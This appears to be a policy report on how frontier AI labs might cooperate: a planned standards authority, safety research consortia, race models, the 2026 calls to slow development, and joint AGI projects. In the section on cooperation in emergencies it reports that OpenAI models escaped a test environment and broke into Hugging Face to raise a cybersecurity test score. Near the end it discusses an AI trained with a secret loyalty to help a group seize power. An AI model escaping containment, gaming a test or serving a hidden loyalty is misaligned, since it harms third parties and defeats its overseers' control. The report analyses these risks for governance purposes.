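In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected it to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, for staff and computing (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

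*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of why the labs gave up on federal oversight, drawing on The Information's reporting. A draft White House order stalled after the heads of Meta and the chip designer Nvidia objected, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The White House therefore had some part in bringing the rivals together, although it won't oversee the result.

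The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how labs should keep their earlier voluntary promises. In September its planners were still considering candidates for its leadership, and Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of training on human feedback, was a possible scientific adviser. The planners hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Stan reported that its membership was also unsettled and its enforcement powers were unclear. The planners didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

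A research consortium produces findings and leaves each member to decide how to use them, whereas a standards body decides what labs ought to do. A lab that helps a consortium develop a test benefits if the test is accurate, but a lab that helps a standards body choose the pass mark would prefer one that its own models meet and a competitor's don't. The head of the Canadian lab Cohere has already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

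A standards authority still needs research, because it can't set a sensible limit on how much help a model may give with biological weapons until someone can measure that help reliably. If the authority develops the tests itself, it will be doing some of a consortium's work, but its members' interest in where the pass mark is set could influence the science, so it would be better for a separate organisation to develop them.

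### Proposals for joint research

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, has called for a "SEMATECH for AI" in The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*. He wants a narrow, temporary consortium with substantial private funding. It would pay for precompetitive research that the market neglects, share the results widely and then close. His proposed research topics include better tests and new kinds of AI beyond large language models.

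The tests are a good choice for labs to share. New kinds of AI are a worse one, even though they are further from today's products, because a lab that thought it had found one would be unlikely to share it with its rivals, and sharing it would speed up everyone's capabilities. Sharing results widely also gives members less reason to pay, as Sematech found when it shortened its members' head start. Frazier also relies on Intel's generous estimate of its savings from Sematech.

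A second proposal is for a research centre that the labs would not own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce Department sponsor the centre and an outside organisation run it under a long-term federal contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way. The new laboratory would develop ways to measure models, study their security risks and advise on export controls. A small version, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

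Such a centre could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. The freedom to publish is also meant to attract people. But recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and this one would depend on the department that closed Natcast. The centre would give the government its own expertise, but rivals would have no particular reason to share anything with one another through it.

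A neutral institute like IMEC, with a separate contract for each lab, would avoid some of these problems. But it would be hard to start without the public funding IMEC had in its early years. An AI institute could start faster by taking over existing tests and hiring people who already run them for several labs.

### A possible design

The most promising design combines an IMEC-style institute with Sematech's dues. The numbers here are only illustrative.

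| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | Any company allowed access under export rules that has trained a model above an agreed level of ability |
| Research | Dangerous-capability tests, interpretability tools, and safety methods with little commercial value |
| Dues | 0.5% of yearly spending on training models, at least $5 million and at most $50 million |
| Staff | 140 permanent employees and 60 researchers on one-year loans |
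| Computing | A cluster for safety research only; members' models stay on their own computers |
| Results | The institute owns them; members use them free at once, and others after six months unless publication would help attackers |
| Leaving | One year's notice |
| End date | Five years, after which members must vote to renew |

Suppose the consortium has seven members. Three spend at least $10 billion a year on training and pay $50 million each, two spend $4 billion and pay $20 million each, and two spend $600 million and pay the $5 million minimum. The budget is $200 million. Employing the 200 staff at $500,000 each would use half of that. Another $80 million would rent about 3,000 advanced chips all year at $3 an hour each. That is enough for a lot of testing but far too few to train a competitive frontier model, which should reassure members.

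The government would convene the members and share information about threats with cleared staff. It could pay for particular projects, since much of the benefit would go to people who aren't the labs' customers. But the basic budget would come from members' dues, so a new administration couldn't close the institute by cancelling a grant.

A lab's results on its own unreleased model would remain private, as do the results of research that a chipmaker funds alone at IMEC. Members could also withhold their training recipes. Developing interpretability tools would require unusually deep access to models, so the institute's staff would do that work on each lab's own computers, under the lab's supervision, and take away only the tools.

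### Where AI differs from chips

Sematech and the VLSI project could put their results into a machine or a wafer that every chipmaker then bought. AI labs have no equivalent supplier. Many use chips from the same makers, but better safety tests can't be supplied as part of a chip. The closest equivalent is an outside group such as SecureBio, which can give every lab the same test. Safety methods are harder to deliver this way because labs build their systems differently. Even in the 2025 exchange, OpenAI had to leave out one type of instruction because the two companies' models handled it differently. The institute would therefore need engineers to adapt each tool for each member. Otherwise, few members could use its results, just as few outsiders could run the Fifth Generation project's software.

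AI researchers also spread ideas when they change employers, which they do often. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had previously worked at OpenAI. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, leaks like this strengthen the case for joint research. They also make it riskier for labs to lend researchers to the institute. A VLSI engineer who heard how a rival had solved a problem still needed a production line to use the solution, but an AI researcher may be able to try it the same day. Researchers on loan should therefore work on the institute's own tests and never on another member's system. Only permanent staff should work on members' systems, and even they may later take a job with a member.

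AI systems are doing a growing share of the labs' research, so a lab could send excellent people and still free ride by keeping its best model, and the computing to run it, for its own projects. The dues rule covers the computing but not the model. If the institute relied on one member's model for its research, that model might also be used to help evaluate itself and its rivals. Using models from several members and comparing their work would be safer, but slower and more expensive.

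Automation also shortens the time that research stays precompetitive. A four-year plan like the VLSI project's would be out of date within months, so the institute's managers would need to change projects every few weeks without a member vote. A system that can do safety research by itself can probably do capabilities research too. The members could share what such a system discovers about safety, but sharing the system itself would give away something close to a training recipe.

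Inequality among members may be the most serious problem. The strongest lab usually encounters new dangers first, so it would give more warnings than it received. It could also lose money. Suppose the institute halves the $60 million a year that the lab would otherwise spend on its own tests, but charges it $50 million in dues. The lab would be $20 million a year worse off. A small lab that saves half of a $20 million testing budget and pays $5 million in dues would gain $5 million.

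The strongest lab might still join to prevent accidents elsewhere, because a disaster at a small competitor could bring lawsuits and new restrictions for the whole industry. If such a disaster would cost the strongest lab $1 billion, cutting its yearly chance by two percentage points would justify the extra $20 million for the institute. But the lab would get this benefit even if it stayed out and let the others pay. The government may therefore have to offer labs an incentive to join. It could, for example, buy models only from members, provided that any company meeting the technical conditions could join.

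Votes would also be hard to allocate. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so one vote per company would give some alliances several votes. Votes in proportion to dues would give control to the three largest payers. The institute could avoid much of this by letting its own scientists choose the projects and giving members a vote only on the budget and renewal. Members would then be less able to correct a bad programme the way Sematech's members did, so they would need to be able to leave fairly quickly.

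## Whether a consortium would slow the race between AI labs

An institute that pools safety tests would leave its members free to race on everything else. It might still make them more careful, depending on why they take risks.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

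A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps its own. If µ is 5, a weak team usually can't make up the difference that way.

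Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (en)

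with a maximum of 1. For four labs with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster.

A lab that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), so the weakest labs take the biggest risks. If every lab's capability is public, only the gap between the top two labs matters. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, which is 0.4 when the gap is 0.2 and e is 0.5. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up the same expected payoff (0.4 × 0.5). If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2.

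The table uses these formulas to work out the chance of disaster after some changes that a merger or a consortium might bring.

| Change | Nobody knows any lab's capability | Each lab knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four labs, e = 0.5, µ = 1) | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Mergers leave two labs | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Cheaper research keeps a fifth lab in the race | 60% | 72% | 67% |
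| Trust halves enmity | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| Shared safety research halves the speed that precautions cost | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| Shared capability research halves the differences between labs | 75% | 84% | 80% |

The last two rows show the effects of changing µ. Halving the speed that labs lose to precautions doubles µ to 2, because labs gain less by skimping. Halving the differences between labs cuts µ to 0.5. The zeros mean only that labs in the model would choose full safety, which the model assumes always works. The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages.

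In this example, what the labs share affects the risk more than whether four labs merge into two, although merging all four would end the race. Cheaper precautions reduce the risk at least as much as the mergers do in every column, while shared capability research does more harm than adding a fifth competitor. This is encouraging for a consortium limited to safety, but halving the cost of precautions would be hard to do.

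### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when no team knows anything about its own or its rivals' capabilities. AI labs already know a good deal about their own models and something about their rivals', and a consortium that revealed members' progress would bring them closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities.

A consortium that let labs see each other's progress could raise or lower the risk. In the starting example, the risk falls from 68% to 61%, but if precautions slow labs down only a little, it rises from 36% to 39%. When each lab knows only its own capability, weak labs take most of the risks but seldom win. When all labs' capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. For labs with the maximum enmity of 1, keeping progress private is always at least as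 safe as making it public.

For the same reason, adding labs sometimes reduces the danger, though it usually increases it. If µ is 5 and each lab knows only its own capability, going from two labs to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because five labs are less likely than two to all be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, an effect the formulas leave out. A consortium can avoid some of this conflict between secrecy and agreement by sharing its tests and keeping members' scores private.

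The model also assumes a single race with one winner. AI labs have overtaken one another several times without ending the competition, and a lab that expects another chance has less reason to take risks. In reality, some precautions also don't slow a lab down, since customers will pay for a model that reliably does what they ask.

### How a consortium might calm the race

Labs that share their results have less to gain from being first. In the model, this lowers enmity, because a lab minds a rival's success less if it will get some of the benefit. A safety institute would do little to lower enmity, since its members would keep their own products and profits. Part-ownership might do more, but Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic and still train models that compete with its models.

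Labs might also take fewer risks if they could see that their rivals were being careful. One market-leading lab has said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. Consortium staff could do some of the checking, but they would see only the work that members brought to them. Most of the VLSI project's work, for example, took place outside its joint laboratory. Evaluators inside each lab would see far more, and labs could let them in without setting up a joint laboratory.

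A common test would give careful labs some protection. A lab that held back a dangerous model could point to the test result and ask why a competitor had released a similar one. But a research consortium can't make members act on a result, and members can easily come to treat a common minimum standard as the most they need to do, as the German carmakers did when they cooperated on diesel exhaust.

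Cooperation may also become a habit that helps in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and alerted law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Engineers who already knew whom to call might have made the connection sooner. But Hugging Face isn't a frontier lab and wouldn't have belonged to a consortium of them, so a warning channel needs a wider membership than a research programme.

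### How it might make the race worse

Any shared research that improves models speeds up every member, and it helps the weaker ones most. The leader then has less time for safety work before its rivals catch up. A consortium can reduce this danger by avoiding capability research, but not eliminate it, because some alignment methods also make models more useful. Its members would also have to turn down the projects they would most like to fund.

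Labs could also take the money a consortium saves them and spend it on secret work. Sematech's members probably cut their own research spending, and nothing would stop an AI lab from putting its savings into a bigger training run. A safety institute, though, would save labs too little for this to matter much. In the earlier illustrative budget, the strongest lab ends up with less to spend on racing, and a small lab gains less than 1% of its training budget.

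The worry is much more serious for a project that trains models jointly. If three labs that each spend $10 billion on training split the cost of a single $10 billion run instead, each would have about $6.7 billion left over. They would presumably spend much of it trying to get ahead of one another, unless the law prevented them.

Sharing research might also increase the number of competitors. Without a consortium, a lab that couldn't afford its own safety tests might give up or sell itself to a larger one. Keeping it in business preserves another approach to AI, but also keeps another competitor in the race. Since tests cost so little compared with training, few labs are likely to survive because of a safety consortium alone.

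### Consortia formed against a rival

Governments have seldom set up consortia to slow anything down. Fear of IBM led to the VLSI association, which prompted Sematech, and the Fifth Generation project prompted rival programmes in the United States and Europe. In each case, domestic companies cooperated more and competition between countries intensified.

The VLSI companies were also competing with a machine that IBM never built. Better information about IBM would probably have calmed them, which seems to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The race model doesn't allow for false alarms, because its teams either know nothing or know the truth. Labs that overestimate a rival's progress may gain from learning how far along it really is.

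An American AI consortium would probably be competing with China. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson explain why speeding up could, in theory, reduce racing later. If the United States were 12 months ahead and gained another six by pooling its computing power, it could spend up to 18 months on safety before China caught up. But if China responded by pooling its own computing power and also gained six months, the lead would return to 12 months and both countries would reach dangerous AI six months sooner. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause and use its lead for safety.

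Past consortia sometimes opened to foreign firms, as Sematech eventually did to foreign chipmakers. A safety institute could admit foreign labs from the start, at least for tests that reveal nothing about how to build a better model. It would still need permission under export rules.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026, leaders of the labs began asking for a slower race. In early June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced his company to pause model training, and that developers might have to slow down while society adapted.

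Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by pressing on. Experts similarly told Fortune that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted the government to support neutral checks and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his call on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

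The main labs had by then been exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum for some time, and this evidently hadn't prevented the acceleration. It may still have made the race less dangerous.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
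3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Amodei wasn't asking labs to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers couldn't study those problems properly. Researchers can study them now, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

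Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). But Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that safety researchers felt their companies were trapped because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped. Some subscribers sued the labs over the alleged slowdown.

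In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to every lab could help it keep its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, even if the proposal is sound.

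On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The labs had asked for help in slowing down together, but in the accord each mainly promised to check itself.

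In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

He also defends competition as a source of safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He is a chief executive praising his own strategy, but the mechanism is believable, and a merger would remove it. He admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds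 up the whole field.

### Four designs for building AGI together

Some proposals go much further than shared safety research and would have labs or countries develop AGI jointly. Hadshar and Davidson consider a single Western project, and Davidson has also suggested a joint project limited to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for a larger group of countries in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little computing power to keep up alone.

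| Design | What members do together | What stays separate | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Western project | Develop all frontier AI | Possibly the companies that adapt and sell its models | Nobody who wants to keep working at the frontier |
| Joint pre-training | Train and test the largest basic models | Fine-tuning, products and sales | Any company, but it can't train larger models by itself |
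| International project | Pay contractors to develop AGI | Smaller models | The draft treaty has no clause for leaving |
| Middle-power partnership | Pool computing, researchers, data and pre-training | National companies' fine-tuning and products | The plan leaves this to the founders |

A single Western project would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside it could still compete. The project might be easier to protect against theft because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, so China might try harder to steal from it. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they could easily be wrong.

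Joint pre-training resembles the arrangement in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model in which firms cooperate on research but compete in the market. The joint project would set the pace at which basic models grow, and more than five companies would fine-tune the models and sell competing products based on them. The project couldn't sell services or lobby politicians, so it would have less influence than a merged lab.

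A consortium would need a law against larger pre-training runs elsewhere, because companies would otherwise use the joint model and train a better one in secret. Even with such a law, companies could race through fine-tuning, which has become much more important since 2024 as labs have trained models to reason. The project would also develop AI agents to help with its own research, so its managers would control some of the most powerful systems in the world and would have to be trusted to use them only for that research. Davidson himself says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

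MacAskill proposes an international project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would agree not to train models using more than a set amount of computing without the project's approval. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

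With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two thirds. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two thirds, and could make major decisions alone too. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding countries, which would guard against this, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

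The other founders would have cruder protection, with half of the computing outside the United States and a kill switch on the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding country could use. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse this, and as an alternative suggests letting each country destroy only its own chips. A country that left and trained a large model without permission would lose all its AI trade with members. This penalty would discourage racing, but it would also leave a dissatisfied member with little choice except to stay.

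A partnership of middle powers would pool resources to give its members an alternative to depending on American or Chinese AI. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing in 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Several countries could share that cost, and their companies could then compete to build on the result.

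The partnership would slow the race only if it led other AI labs to be more careful. Abecassis and colleagues hope that its commitment to responsible development would attract researchers and push competitors to follow. In the race model, though, it is one more team, formed because its members feared the leaders. MacAskill mentions the best precedent, Airbus, which European countries created partly to prevent an American monopoly in airliners. Airbus now has most of the market. That was good for airlines, but an equally successful AI project would make it harder for the leaders to slow down.

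### Too much power or too little control

The managers of a merged Western project could slow it down without being overtaken by a Western rival. A consortium's managers could not impose a slowdown, because a member that disagreed could go on training its own models. But nobody could challenge a merged project, so anyone choosing between the two has to weigh that danger against the danger of a race that nobody can stop.

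Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group could use a single project to seize power. The group might train an AI with a secret loyalty to itself, and few experts outside the project would have the skill to discover it. The government would be a weaker check on the project because the two would work closely together. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, the project could keep them for its own use. Its founders could write rules against this, but a later government could change them. Natcast's legal independence didn't save it after a change of administration.

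The case for a merger depends largely on how likely one thinks each risk is. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI disaster by a fifth and raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the merger lowers it by only two points, which is less than the added risk of dictatorship, but if the chance is 50%, the merger lowers it by ten. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why they prefer several projects. MacAskill has become less sure about his proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

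Governments could also control the pace without owning a project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several labs could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Amodei's speed limits would have a similar purpose. A consortium could develop the tests such a body would need. The body would still be powerful, since its officials could favour one lab or bend to political pressure. But they could only stop a model, whereas the managers of a merged project could also use it.
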